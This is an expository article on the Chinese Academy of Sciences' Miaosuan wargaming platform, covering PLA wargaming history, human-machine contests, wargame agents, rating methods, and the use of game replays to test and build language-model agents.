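# Miaosuan: the Chinese Academy of Sciences platform for AI wargaming

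## The AI wargame contests of 2017 to 2019

Miaosuan (庙算·智胜) is an online wargaming platform on which people and computer programs fight tactical battles against each other. The Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences (CASIA), a civilian state research institute in Beijing, built it. The first half of the name, 庙算 (*miaosuan*), is an old military term meaning "temple calculation". It refers to the practice in ancient China of rulers and generals weighing up a campaign in the ancestral temple before the army marched. Sun Tzu ends the first chapter of *The Art of War* by remarking that the side which comes out ahead in this calculation has more in its favour before any fighting starts. The second half, 智胜, means roughly "victory by intelligence".

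A wargame is a simulated battle between a red side and a blue side. The Prussian von Reisswitz devised the modern form in 1811, and for most of the time since, players have moved pieces across a paper map by hand. *Intelligent Decision Making Technology and Challenge of Wargame* (Yin, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), a survey from CASIA, divides the computer version into four parts: the units, such as a tank platoon or an infantry squad; the map; the scenario, which sets each side's forces and objectives; and the rules, which determine what happens when one unit fires on another. Players see only what their own units can see. Every attack depends partly on chance, usually a simulated roll of two dice, so the same order can destroy a squad in one game and have no effect in another.

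### An army without a recent war

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, last fought a war in 1979, against Vietnam. *Learning Without Fighting*, an April 2019 article in China Brief by Elsa Kania, an American analyst of the Chinese military, starts from this fact and is the main English account of the first AI wargame contests. Counter-piracy patrols and peacekeeping teach officers little about fighting a strong enemy, and there is intense concern in China about "peace disease". Wargames offer a cheap substitute for combat experience. *Learning Warfare from the Laboratory*, which Kania and Ian Burns McCaslin wrote for the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a Washington think tank, takes its title from the Chinese idea that officers can study war in a laboratory when they have no war to study. Kania and McCaslin found that the PLA prefers computer wargames to other kinds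 and uses them above all to train commanders in making decisions, a long-standing weakness.

The PLA's early attempts at computer wargaming went badly. Dean Cheng, a specialist on the Chinese military, recounted their history in *The People's Liberation Army on Wargaming*, published by War on the Rocks in 2015. Staff colleges and regional headquarters each ran their own centres, the games had little in common, and programmers and officers worked together poorly. PLA writers admitted that leaders did not trust the software and units did not want to use it.

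In 1997 the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA, reportedly ordered Hu Xiaofeng, a systems engineer who later became a major general, to take over the work. Hu moved to the National Defense University, the PLA's senior school for officers, and two years later the PLA brought its scattered wargaming laboratories together there under his direction. His team interviewed hundreds of officers and wrote more than ten million lines of code. Its first series, Whetstone, trained commanders to run a campaign across a whole war zone. A later series, Absolute Victory, added economics and politics and raised the game to the level of national strategy. According to War on the Rocks, the PLA wanted such systems to provide faster decisions and practice at deciding with incomplete information. It also wanted results that players would believe. Earlier games had followed a script or the umpire's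 opinion, whereas a computer could show the calculation behind a high casualty figure.

Good artificial opponents were harder to find. Pei-Shiue Hsieh, a researcher at a Taiwanese defence institute, explains why in *From Chess to Warfighting* (2021). The computer player in a conventional wargame follows if-then rules that experts have written in advance. However many rules they add, it cannot handle a situation they did not foresee, and updating it by hand is slow. This is a serious limit for an army that wants a convincing "blue force", the PLA's name for the units that play the enemy in training.

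### What AlphaGo changed

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the London company DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go by four games to one. According to Hsieh, it relied on two neural networks and a search procedure rather than a list of expert rules. The first network was trained on about 30 million moves from 160,000 human games and proposed promising moves. The second estimated who was winning. The search procedure sampled possible continuations and chose the move with the best chance of winning. A later version, AlphaGo Zero, learned by playing against itself instead of from human games, and it found moves that surprised human players.

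Kania writes in China Brief that Chinese strategists saw from AlphaGo that a program could devise better tactics than a human player in a game comparable to a wargame, and that AlphaGo became something of an inspiration for the PLA's wargaming. In 2017, Hu and two colleagues published "AlphaGo's breakthrough and challenges of wargaming". According to a survey by Yin and colleagues, Hu argued that the hard part of wargaming is simulating intelligent human behaviour, and that the obstacle is a machine's poor grasp of the battlefield situation. He saw AlphaGo's methods as a new opportunity to overcome it.

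It is debatable how far the comparison holds, because Go lacks much of what makes a battle difficult. Both Go players see the whole board and use the same kind of stones, and captures do not depend on dice. A Go player makes about 150 decisions in a game, while Yin and colleagues put the figure for a wargame in the thousands. The two sides in a wargame usually have unequal forces, can act at the same time, and cannot recover lost units. A large wargame may have more than a hundred types of unit. Hsieh adds that the rules of Go stay the same, which allowed AlphaGo's training to accumulate, while wargame designers must keep revising their rules as weapons and ideas about fighting change. AlphaGo had shown that a machine could learn to plan in a game too large for exhaustive calculation, but not that the same method would work under uncertainty.

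On 20 July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, asking for AI to serve as "a strong support to command decision-making, military deductions" and defence equipment. Kania, who quotes the passage in China Brief, explains "military deductions" (军事推演) as wargaming together with operations research, the mathematical study of military problems. In October Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's 19th Congress that the PLA should speed up "military intelligentization". PLA writers call today's war "informatized", meaning that networks and information systems shape it, and they expect "intelligentized warfare" (智能化战争), shaped by AI, to follow. The first AI wargame contest took place two months after the plan was issued, before Xi's speech. Its organisers had probably begun work before the plan appeared, so the plan is better evidence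 of official backing than of where the idea came from.

### Prophet, Xiao Yi and their opponents

The contest was part of the first national Artificial Intelligence and Wargaming Forum, which met in September 2017 at the National Defense University's Joint Operations Academy. One of its sponsors was the China Institute of Command and Control (CICC), a learned society that also writes technical standards for the field, including *Requirements for the design of an intelligent wargame system* (2025). CASIA presented an AI system called Prophet 1.0 (先知1.0), which beat human teams seven to one without human help during play. In December 2017 it beat what Kania calls top teams three to one.

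Chinese researchers call this kind of event "human-machine confrontation" (人机对抗). In the CASIA survey, the phrase also refers to a research method in which contests with people show how good a program is and where it needs to improve. Researchers had already used chess, Go, poker and the video game StarCraft in this way. The contests also left records, and Kania points out in China Brief that developers could use such data for machine learning.

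The Chinese Academy of Launch Vehicle Technology, which develops rockets, ran a second series of matches. In April 2018 it held a contest called Decisive Victory (决胜千里), in which an "AI commander program" named Xiao Yi (小奕) played against people from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Tsinghua University and reportedly beat them six to two. The platform they played on was also called Decisive Victory, and its owners offered it as an open place to develop and train decision-making models for aerospace systems. CASIA's own agent, a program that plays by itself, also competed on the platform.

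The Prophet–Battle Sage competition (先知·兵圣; "Battle Sage" is a traditional title of Sun Tzu), held from September to December 2018, widened the contest format. Universities, research institutes and technology companies entered their own agents, which played against people in some rounds and against each other in others. The organisers intended it as an open test platform that would improve both the human players and the programs. Kania gives no results for the competition but reports plans to move on from simple land battles to naval, air and cyber warfare.

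The machine-against-machine rounds became a regular part of Chinese wargaming. Yin and colleagues write that since 2017 dozens of teams, and in some years a hundred or more, have entered agents in the country's wargame contests, where the best programs go on to play against people or alongside them in mixed teams. A separate national competition, mainly for students, also began in 2017. CICC runs it every year with the government's national defence education office, and Hsieh notes that military colleges are strongly represented among the entrants. A student team's win in this competition differs from a win by Prophet, but reports on Chinese wargaming often treat the two kinds of contest together.

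### How much the scores prove

The scores come from Chinese reports published within days of the matches. Kania cites the news site Science Network and the state-run newspaper Global Times for Prophet, and the rocket academy's own announcement for Xiao Yi. She names neither the scenarios nor the forces on each side. It is unclear whether "seven to one" counts individual games or something else, such as the number of teams Prophet defeated.

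If each point stands for one game, a machine with an even chance in each game would win by seven to one or better in 9 cases out of 256, or about 3.5%. Luck is therefore a poor explanation of the September match. The chance is about 14% for six to two or better and 31% for three to one or better, so Xiao Yi's win is weaker evidence than it looks. Prophet's second win is hardly evidence at all on its own, though it is somewhat stronger because it followed the first.

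Besides skill and chance, the scenario can affect who wins, because wargame scenarios are often lopsided. In one common type, according to Yin and colleagues, red has the weaker force but better reconnaissance, while blue has more tanks. A program that always commanded the stronger side could win seven games out of eight without playing better than its opponents. Swapping sides after each game would deal with the problem, but Kania does not say whether the organisers did so.

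The opponents' skill matters just as much, and "top teams" could mean experienced officers or the best of a group of students. Xiao Yi's opponents came from a scientific academy and a civilian university, and nothing in the report suggests that they commanded troops or played wargames at a high level. AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol was good evidence of the program's strength because he had an international record, whereas Chinese wargaming had only just acquired a national competition in 2017.

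The scores also don't show how Prophet worked, and it may not have taught itself to fight. Yin and colleagues state that most agents in the Chinese contests followed rules which their builders had drawn from the experience of human players. Such programs are easier to build and to adapt to a new scenario. If Prophet was one of them, its victory showed that well-chosen rules, applied quickly and without lapses of attention, could beat the human players it faced. That would be a useful result for anyone who needed a better training opponent, but it would not show that a machine could discover new tactics.

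The origin of Prophet is also uncertain. Hsieh describes a system of the same name as the AI for *Mozi: Future Commander*, a commercial Chinese wargame modelled on the British game *Command: Modern Operations*, and does not mention CASIA. Kania's attribution to CASIA is more trustworthy for the 2017 matches because she relied on reports from the days they took place. She also says that the contests began with simple land battles, which fits poorly with *Mozi*, since the British game it is modelled on covers land, sea, air and electronic warfare together. Two programs may have shared the name, or a later version of Prophet may have moved to other software. *A Study of the Transformation in PLA Wargaming*, an article by Chang in a Taiwanese naval journal, lists a "Prophet" among the PLA's AI decision systems, but this may not be the program of 2017. The only evidence linking Prophet to Miaosuan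 is that CASIA built both.

By 2019 AI research had moved closer to wargames. DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the top rank in StarCraft II, a video game of armies and bases, and placed above 99.8% of active players on the game's European server. StarCraft has hidden information, thousands of decisions in a game and units that must work together, so several of the objections to drawing conclusions about war from Go did not apply to AlphaStar. Yin and colleagues write that researchers then urgently needed a new environment for human-machine confrontation. They proposed the wargame because it adds two difficulties that StarCraft largely lacks: sides of unequal strength, and a roll of the dice in every exchange of fire, with no way to replace destroyed units.

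## The platform, its rules and its first agents, 2020 to 2023

CASIA had an environment of this kind online by November 2020, and it may have launched earlier. Two Chinese journal articles cite a CASIA website called the "real-time strategy human-machine confrontation platform" (即时策略人机对抗平台), accessed on 1 and 13 November of that year.

Later sources refer to a CASIA portal called the Turing website (图灵网). In their survey of wargame AI, Yin and colleagues write that the institute built it "recently", which could mean any time from 2020 to 2022. They submitted the survey in June 2021 but must have revised it before the journal printed it in May 2023, because it cites an article from October 2022.

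Neither website's name includes the word Miaosuan. The survey uses it only for a contest, the Miaosuan Cup (庙算杯), while *WGSR-Bench* (Yin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses it for the whole platform. The two papers share their first and last authors, and both describe wargames between people and AI programs on a CASIA platform. They most likely describe the same platform, which was renamed.

### Matches and contests

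According to *WGSR-Bench*, people and AI development teams from thousands of organisations have played on Miaosuan in tournaments and routine matches. Neither paper gives the registration conditions, so it is unclear whether any member of the public could join.

The platform offers the same three kinds of match as the national contests: machine against machine, human against machine, and mixed teams. Matches between machines let developers easily run many games and compare programs, while human opponents can expose weaknesses that other programs do not exploit. Mixed matches are the hardest to learn from, because a team's victory does not show how much the program contributed. Yin and colleagues point out that the combined ability of cooperating units is not the sum of their individual abilities, so the usual methods of dividing the credit do not work well.

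Little information is available about the Miaosuan Cup. The survey mentions a test tournament in which players and experts rated AlphaWar, an agent from CASIA, but it gives no date, list of entrants or final standings. The tournament took place no later than May 2023. *WGSR-Bench* confirms that Miaosuan hosts tournaments but names no winners.

### How a game runs

In a common type of scenario, the two sides compete to seize and hold certain points on the map. The map consists of hexagons, and each side usually commands between three and thirty units. A game lasts from a few hundred to 2,880 time steps.

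Both sides begin by moving towards the middle of the map without knowing where the enemy is. Terrain can block a unit's view or hide the unit. Red, usually the weaker side, may have a loitering munition, a small armed drone that circles over an area and can search for blue's tanks. Once the sides meet, the fighting is continuous, and a small change of plan can alter the result.

*More Like Real World Game Challenge for Partially Observable Multi-Agent Cooperation* (Yao, Feng and Yin, 2023) describes a simplified version of the game that CASIA made for AI researchers. Its numbers are sample settings, not Miaosuan's own, but they show how tactics arise from the units' attributes. A tank crosses a hexagon in one time step, while an infantry squad needs five. An enemy can see the tank from ten hexagons away but the infantry from only five, and some terrain shortens these distances. The tank can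 fire as soon as it stops, but an armoured vehicle, which the paper calls a "chariot", needs two time steps to prepare.

Against a tank, each shot from the vehicle has a 60% chance of doing 1.5 points of damage, while each shot from the tank has an 80% chance of doing 1.2. The vehicle therefore averages 0.90 points per shot and the tank 0.96, so the vehicle's heavier weapon gives it no advantage in an open exchange, and the delay puts it further behind. It needs protection, for instance by infantry that can hide nearby and watch for the enemy.

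The full wargame has a more elaborate procedure for combat. Yin and colleagues list four steps:

1. The program sets an attack level.
2. It adjusts the attack level.
3. It looks up a first result with the help of a dice roll.
4. It adjusts that result, again with dice, to reach the final outcome.

The survey does not reproduce the tables, but an invented example shows how much the dice can matter. Suppose that, at a certain attack level, a total of ten or more on two dice destroys the target, seven to nine suppresses it (temporarily limits its ability to act), and anything lower has no effect. The attack then destroys the target in 6 cases out of 36, suppresses it in 15 and has no effect in 15. Before the final adjustment, even the right order would have no effect about 42% of the time.

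### Why wargames are hard to learn

Yin and colleagues explain why unequal sides, dice and permanent losses, which set wargames apart from StarCraft, make it hard to train an agent. Chance in a wargame determines whether an action works, rather than which cards a player holds, as in poker.

Chance makes it hard for a program to tell a good decision from a lucky one. The invented attack above destroys its target one time in six. If a better attack succeeded one time in four, a program would have to try each about 190 times before the difference stood out clearly from luck (by two standard errors). Most decisions in a wargame affect the result less directly than an attack does. Permanent losses make the problem worse. For expert players, losing a unit often means losing the game, so one roll can greatly change the value of a position.

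Self-play, in which a program improves by playing against itself, is harder when the sides are unequal. In Go or StarCraft, both copies start with roughly equal chances, and each gives the other useful practice. If red is much weaker than blue, red may lose nearly every game and learn little about which of its moves were better. Yin and colleagues conclude that the weaker side needs its own training scheme.

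In game theory, the recommended strategy is a Nash equilibrium, which in a two-player game of pure conflict guarantees the best result against a perfect opponent. For red, the weaker side, that result may still be a defeat. Yin and colleagues suggest that red may do better by finding and exploiting its opponent's mistakes, although this carries more risk.

The units' actions also take different lengths of time. In the simplified game, a tank can cross five hexagons in the time an infantry squad takes to cross one. If the side then gains an advantage, the program has to work out whether the infantry's single order or one of the tank's five led to it. Most methods for training a team of agents assume that all the agents act at the same time. Yao and colleagues built their simplified game partly because other researchers had no standard environment for studying this problem.

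Yin and colleagues knew of no published work that had solved the problems of unequal sides and chance in wargames. Earlier experiments with learning agents had avoided unequal sides by using small, symmetrical battles between tanks and other vehicles.

### Agents that follow rules

Rule-based agents are the most common kind in Chinese contests, and CASIA calls them "knowledge-driven". Many follow the "OODA loop", the American military theorist John Boyd's model of decision-making, in which a commander repeatedly observes, orients, decides and acts. Such an agent collects information about the enemy, its own units and the terrain, classifies the situation, selects a response from its library and issues orders.

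Yin and colleagues divide such a library into three layers. The lowest holds facts, such as how fast a tank moves. The middle layer holds rules for particular tasks, such as attacking a unit or holding a point. The top layer chooses between these tasks and is the hardest to write because it requires judging the whole battle.

Breeze 1.0 (微风1.0), from the Information Engineering University, a PLA institution, commands small forces. It uses a behaviour tree, a branching set of conditions and actions, and has different tactics for different scenarios. CASIA's Zidong Zhijian 2.0 (紫冬智剑2.0) commands larger groups and follows the OODA loop. It describes every battle in the same general terms and breaks its missions into smaller tasks, so it can adapt quickly to a new scenario. According to the survey, some agents of this type have reached the level of expert players in particular scenarios. Their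 builders can also explain why an agent made a given move, but the agents' performance is limited by the human knowledge built into them.

### Agents that learn

A data-driven agent learns its tactics from game records or its own play, usually through reinforcement learning. In this method, a program receives a description of the current situation, chooses an action and then receives a reward, a number that measures how well it is doing. Over many games, it adjusts its policy, the function that maps situations to actions, to increase its expected total reward.

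Developers have to decide what to reward an agent for. In the simplified game of Yao and colleagues, the standard reward compares the damage a side inflicts with the damage it suffers. This suits a plain firefight, but when the goal is to seize points, an agent trained on this reward alone might learn to destroy tanks and neglect the objective.

Because the method needs so many games, developers usually split the work between "actors" and a "learner". Each actor is a copy of the program that plays games and sends records of the situations, actions and rewards to the central learner. The learner uses these records to improve the policy, then sends the new version back to the actors. Dozens or thousands of actors can play at the same time. Some records will come from a slightly outdated policy, and the learner can correct for this by weighting them differently. In a wargame, red and blue each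 need their own policy, so developers have to run this process for both.

Yin, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Distributed Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tried it on a wargame with unequal sides. They trained one program for red and another for blue, each on about 200,000 games. Training took five days on a single computer with four consumer graphics cards, whereas DeepMind trained AlphaStar for 44 days on far more hardware. The programs went through twenty generations, with opponents that included earlier versions, and grew stronger when measured against a simple demonstration program and three expert-level agents that had taken no part in the training. The experiment shows that a small laboratory can train a wargame agent that improves, but not that such an agent will reach the level of the best human players.

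AlphaWar, CASIA's best-known learning agent, is a separate program. It combines self-play with supervised learning, in which a program learns to reproduce the decisions in a set of examples. Yin and colleagues write that this combination gave AlphaWar varied strategies and made it less likely to depend on a single plan that an opponent could defeat.

Other teams mix rules with learning. The Officers College of the People's Armed Police, China's paramilitary force, built the rule-based agent Poxiao Xingchen 2.0 (破晓星辰2.0) around a library of human strategies, then improved the library with "ant colony" or "wolf pack" algorithms. These search methods try many candidate solutions at once and concentrate on the promising ones, loosely imitating how animals find food.

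Another kind of mixture divides the game by phase. Rules handle the opening deployment, when the program receives almost no feedback, and a learned policy takes over when the fighting starts. The boundary between the phases is difficult to set, and a poor deployment limits what the learned policy can achieve. Yin and colleagues consider the choice between the kinds of mixture an open question.

### AlphaWar's Turing test

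Yin and colleagues say in a single sentence that AlphaWar "passed the Turing test" in 2020 in matches against expert players. Chen's South China Morning Post article, *Chinese AI plays war games like a human*, reports that experienced military strategists had played many rounds with or against AlphaWar without identifying it as a machine. The two accounts describe the judges differently, since an expert wargame player is not necessarily a military strategist.

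In the original test, proposed by the British mathematician Alan Turing in 1950, a judge exchanges written messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. In a wargame, the judge would have to decide from the moves. Neither account gives the number of judges, the number of games or the proportion of wrong answers. It is also unclear whether the judges knew they might be facing a machine. The result is meaningful if they knew and still guessed no better than chance, but much less so if CASIA merely asked players after ordinary matches whether they had noticed anything odd.

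Even a strict version of the test would show only that AlphaWar played like a person, not that it played better than one. A beginner's moves also look human. AlphaGo Zero might have failed such a test because its moves were surprising. Yin and colleagues say AlphaWar's result demonstrates the technical advantages of reinforcement learning, but they do not provide a record of wins and losses against strong players, which would support that claim better.

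The ratings from the Miaosuan Cup are more informative about AlphaWar's strength. Players and experts compared it with the top-ranked human player on five abilities: use of weapons, use of terrain, coordination of forces, quality of strategy and speed of reaction. Chen reports that it trailed the top human players in coordination and use of weapons. Weak coordination would be expected if training a team whose members act at different speeds is as hard as the survey suggests. The ratings are opinions, though, and Yin and colleagues acknowledge that researchers do not yet know how such categories relate to a real commander's skills.

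### What a rating can hide

For a numerical measure of strength, wargame researchers often use the Elo system, which the physicist Arpad Elo developed for chess. Each player has a rating, and the difference between two ratings predicts the result. If player A has rating a and player B has rating b, A's expected score is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((b − a)/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0. Equal ratings give 0.5, and a lead of 400 points gives about 0.91. After the game, A's new rating is a + K × (S − E), where S is the actual score and K, often 32, controls how fast ratings change.

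The formula assumes that strength can be measured on a single scale, so if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A should beat C. Wargames can violate this assumption. In a hypothetical example with three agents, A hides its units and waits in ambush, B rushes straight for the objective, and C advances slowly behind its scouts. A always destroys B's careless columns, B always reaches the objective before C, and C's scouts always find A's hidden units.

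All three start at 1500. When A beats B, A rises to 1516 and B falls to 1484. B then beats C, and C beats A. After these three games the ratings are about 1498 for A and 1501 for each of the others. Elo now predicts that A will win about half its games against B, but A will win all of them. More games won't correct this error. If the researchers fit the ratings to all the results at once, the three agents get exactly equal ratings, because each has won half its games.

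Such circles also occur in Xiangqi, or Chinese chess, even though both players see the whole board. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *JiangJun*, found them in a study of more than 10,000 records of human games. In training, an agent that learns only to beat its latest version may move from ambush to scouting to rushing and back to ambush, winning at each stage without becoming stronger overall. Developers try to prevent this by keeping old versions as opponents.

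A more complex version of Elo adds numbers to each rating to represent which styles beat which. Yin and colleagues regard it as an improvement but note that it keeps other faults, such as ratings that depend on the order of the games. A table showing how each agent fared against every other would avoid the problem in the example but would require many more matches. The table would also be more useful to someone choosing a training opponent, who needs to know which styles of play an agent can defeat.

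## Replays as test and training material for language models, 2024 to 2026

By June 2025 the Miaosuan archive held more than 400,000 replays, the stored records of finished games. Yin and colleagues write in *WGSR-Bench* that tens of thousands of people from more than 7,000 organisations had taken part, along with more than 1,000 agents. The games cover 225 scenarios, some of which allow more than a hundred units on one side. The archive takes up about two terabytes as text, or roughly five megabytes a game. Software can also redraw the games as pictures and video, which would take up more than a petabyte (a million gigabytes).

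An agent can learn from such records by imitating strong players, a method that CICC's *Technical requirements for algorithms and models of intelligent wargaming systems* (2025) recommends because it shortens training. A program can also learn from finished games to predict who will win. Researchers can stop a replay at any point and ask a person or a program what is happening and what to do next.

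The archive's size is less impressive if most of the games are between machines, and Yin and colleagues do not give the proportion. Judging by CASIA's 2022 training experiment, machines could play 400,000 games within a week, whereas games between skilled people are much harder to obtain.

### A test made from replays

A large language model is a program that learns from vast amounts of text to produce text, and many also accept images. WGSR-Bench tests how well these models reason about a battle. Its designers objected that earlier tests in games such as StarCraft mainly recorded who won, which does not show where a player's reasoning went wrong. They therefore wrote 1,208 questions, with separate ones for reading the situation, understanding the opponent and choosing a plan.

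About 150 volunteers, some from military academies, also answered questions. The regular group knew basic game theory but had little practical experience. The middle group were experienced players, and the elite group were national-level competitors and teachers of military strategy. For the questions on the situation, Yin and colleagues give a single score for all the volunteers combined.

| Subject | Questions | Human scores | Model scores |
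|---|---|---|---|
| Situation | 424 | All 79.9 | Doubao-v1 58.2; Qwen-VL-Max 44.0; GLM-4V 27.0; Qwen-VL-Plus 26.4 |
| Opponent | 420 | Regular 77.9; middle 85.7; elite 85.5 | DeepSeek R1 49.1; Qwen3 47.9; DeepSeek V3 45.9 |
| Plan | 364 | Regular 45.0; middle 80.7; elite 92.3 | GPT-4.1 60.0; Claude 3.7 56.9; Qwen 2.5 VL 51.1; Gemini 2.5 30.0 |

All these models date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the scores don't show what models can do in late 2026. Each model answered questions on only one subject, so its scores don't measure its overall ability. The American models, GPT-4.1, Claude and Gemini, were tested only on planning.

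### Reading the situation

The situation questions are multiple choice and cover terrain, the identity of units, their positions, the balance of forces and the overall state of the battle. Doubao-v1, from the Chinese company ByteDance, came closest to the human volunteers on positions. It scored 71.3 on the relative positions of units, against 80.1 for the volunteers.

The widest gap was in "complex situation analysis", which requires a player to combine many pieces of information into one judgement. Humans scored 85.9 and the best model, GLM-4V, scored 37.5. Yin and colleagues conclude that the models had fundamental limitations in this kind of thinking, but the evidence is weak. The four models' scores correspond exactly to 9, 7, 3 and 2 right answers out of 24, so the category probably contained only 24 questions. If each question offered four answers, random guessing would get nine or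 more right about one time in eight.

This small category also has a large effect on the overall score, because that score is an unweighted average of six categories. Without it, the volunteers still outscore the models, but their lead over Doubao-v1 shrinks from 21.7 points to 14.7.

### Understanding the opponent

Some of the opponent questions show part of a player's moves and ask whether that player seeks or avoids risk, or prefers quick gains to long-term ones. Others give the player's character and ask for the most likely next move. DeepSeek R1 averaged about 57 on the questions about character and 40 on those about the next move. The regular and middle groups of volunteers did better at predicting moves than at judging character, and the elite group did about equally well at both.

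DeepSeek R1 correctly identified 84.0% of the players with long-term aims, slightly more than the experienced human players did. However, it identified only 45.2% of those who wanted quick gains, compared with 87.8% for the same human group. A model that tended to answer "long-term" regardless of the moves would produce this pattern. Yin and colleagues suspect that the models had picked up a general preference for patient strategies from their training text.

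The paper also does not explain how the right answers were decided. For example, a player may attack because they like taking risks or because every alternative is worse. If the answers came from expert judgement, the human scores partly measure how much players agree with each other.

### Choosing a plan

The planning questions show a map with the forces and recent moves, and many require a written plan. Another language model, Qwen-2.5-VL-72B, marks the answers. It gives one to five points each for factual accuracy, logic, sound principles, prediction of consequences, and clarity and completeness, with a bonus point for originality. It also compares each answer with a reference answer, and the system converts the result to a score out of 100.

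On these questions GPT-4.1 beat the regular volunteers by 15 points, although the volunteers had beaten every model by almost 29 points or more on the opponent questions. Beginners may be worse at planning than at reading people. The marking may also explain the result, because a marker that rewards clear and complete answers will favour a model that writes fluent paragraphs over a volunteer who writes two lines. The marker may also have been a weak judge of maps, since a model from its own family scored only 51.1 on the same questions.

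Yin and colleagues say the models' worst weakness in planning is cooperation between units, citing a 33-point gap between GPT-4.1 and the elite players. Their figures do not support that claim for GPT-4.1, which trailed the elite players by 30.7 to 33.3 points in all four types of game and did slightly worse in plain conflict than in cooperation. The claim fits Claude 3.7 better, since it scored 50.6 on cooperation and about 60 on the other three types.

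The models' accuracy varied more clearly with the length of the plan, falling from 60–70% for sequences of 50 to 100 steps to 35–40% for whole campaigns of more than 150 steps. Yin and colleagues nevertheless expected that better designs and specialised training could bring models to the level of experienced players within two or three development cycles.

### Language models as players

Yin and colleagues also built an agent around a language model from the Chinese company Zhipu. The model chose objectives, and conventional rule-based functions turned them into plans. The agent played against simple "demo" programs in 16 Miaosuan scenarios and won about 41% of its games. It won 63% when the demo program commanded blue and 19% when it commanded red. In one scenario the agent won every game against blue and none against red, so the choice of sides probably decided the result.

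These results are poor, and the opponent may have been a program that issues random orders. The developer kit in CICC's 2025 standard for wargame systems, which CASIA helped to write, contains a demo program of this kind. If Yin and colleagues used it, their agent failed to win most of its games against an opponent with no plan. They call their version preliminary, though, and had not yet connected the parts that would assess the situation and the opponent.

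A more elaborate agent did much better. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Technology Based on Large Language Model for Wargame*, wanted to command large forces without writing new rules or paying for long training. They submitted the paper in September 2024, and their team overlaps with that of WGSR-Bench. They cite CASIA's platform under its older name, the "real-time strategy" platform, so their games very probably took place on Miaosuan. Their agent works in five steps:

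1. The language model gives each team of units a broad task, such as taking a control point.
2. The teams communicate, so that one can come to another's aid.
3. The model divides each team's task into smaller tasks for individual units.
4. The agent keeps a memory on which the model can draw for later decisions.
5. After a defeat, the model writes a review of what went wrong and uses it in the next game.

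Wang and colleagues illustrate the second step with a situation in which Team 3 has only one vehicle left to take a point. Without communication, the two teams nearby do nothing, but with it Team 1 moves up in support. Their example of a review comes from a game in which red's vehicles drove ahead of the infantry and into an ambush. After several more games, the vehicles stayed behind the infantry and fewer were lost. The model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, did not change, so this improvement did not require the hundreds of thousands of games that reinforcement learning can use.

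The agent played both sides on a fixed map against AlphaWar, ZdzjAgent and a demo program. ZdzjAgent is probably CASIA's rule-based agent Zidong Zhijian, since the initials match.

| Opponent | Wins as red | Wins as blue |
|---|---|---|
| DemoAgent | 90% | 98% |
| ZdzjAgent | 60% | 88% |
| AlphaWar | 64% | 86% |
| Average | 71.3% | 90.7% |

The agent won 81% of its games overall, and about 75% without the easy games against the demo program, a substantial lead over two of CASIA's established agents. All the opponents were programs, so the figures do not show how the agent would fare against expert human players. An agent such as AlphaWar can also play worse in a scenario that differs from those it trained on.

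Wang and colleagues removed parts of the agent one at a time to see which mattered. The win rate fell to 74.4% without communication between teams and to 78% without memory. The win rate for every pairing is an even percentage, which suggests 50 games per pairing and 300 for each version of the agent. With that many games, the drop without communication is about two standard errors and probably real, but the drop without memory could easily be chance.

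Wang and colleagues then held a tournament between the four programs on three maps. Their agent won between 76% and 80% of its games on each map. AlphaWar finished second, ahead of ZdzjAgent, on two maps but fell behind it on the third, where their win rates were 55.3% and 61.4%. A rating from a single map could therefore have put the two older agents in the wrong order.

Other Chinese researchers continued in this direction, although the abstracts of their papers do not mention Miaosuan. *Dynamic Task Planning for Wargaming Based on Large Language Models* (Liu, Ma and Zhang, 2026) puts DeepSeek-V3 at the centre of a similar hierarchy, where the model makes an overall plan, then reassesses and updates the tasks during the game. *Construction Approach of LLM-empowered Tactical Wargame Decision-making Agents* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) examines how to combine language models with older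 methods, including behaviour trees and reinforcement learning.

### Predicting the winner

Replays can also be used in research without language models. *An Interpretable Wargame Situation Prediction Method Based on Heterogeneous Graph Neural Networks* (Chen, Shang and colleagues, 2025) used 108 land battles played on Miaosuan in 2021. Most of the team work at Chongqing University, but one member is from CASIA, and a CASIA laboratory paid for the research through a fund for outside projects.

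The WarGraph program represents each moment of a game as a set of networks whose points are units and map hexagons. The links record relations such as which units can see, scout or attack each other. A Transformer (the type of neural network behind most language models) then tracks how these networks change over time. The Transformer weights each moment by how much it contributes to the prediction, and a player reviewing the game can use these weights to look for turning points.

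Chen and colleagues report an accuracy of 90.91% for WarGraph, about nine percentage points higher than other methods. Almost all the scores in their main comparison correspond to whole numbers of games out of 22, so WarGraph apparently predicted 20 of 22 test games correctly and the best other methods predicted 18. A difference of two games is too small to establish that WarGraph is better. With only 22 games, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 72% to 97%. The archive contains enough games for a much more reliable test.

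### Choosing between models during a game

In *Online Model-Pool Selection and Fusion for Adaptive MARL in Wargames* (2026), Zhou, Ma and colleagues at the Beijing Institute of Technology and two partner institutions ran three types of neural network on Miaosuan instead of relying on one program. A selector estimates in real time which network is the most reliable. A further step combines the outputs of all three, weighting some more heavily than others.

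The combination raised average accuracy from 95.47% for the best single network to 99.82%, without additional training. Accuracy normally means agreement with a set of correct answers, but a wargame situation usually has more than one good move. An agent could therefore score highly and still lose to an opponent whose tactics the answers did not cover.

### A standard for connecting agents

Each of these projects needed a way to pass information from the game to a program and the program's orders back to the game. On 27 November 2025 CICC issued a standard for this, T/CICC 31006-2025. CASIA proposed it and led the drafting group, which also included universities, companies and a PLA institution. The standard covers wargame systems for defence education, emergency drills and business simulations.

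It requires every agent to provide the same five functions. Three prepare the agent for a scenario, turn each new situation into a list of orders, and clear the agent's memory after the game. The other two, which are specific to language models, load the model and translate its written orders into commands the game can carry out. If a model writes "send the tanks to the northern hill", for example, the translation function has to supply each unit's identity, the type of action, the destination and details such as speed.

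The game must give the agent a written description and a simplified picture of the situation. Because language models can be slow to answer, the standard also requires the system to let them reply without delaying everything else. Agents that follow these rules should be able to join a game without code changes, which would make it easier to compare a language model with a rule-based program on equal terms.

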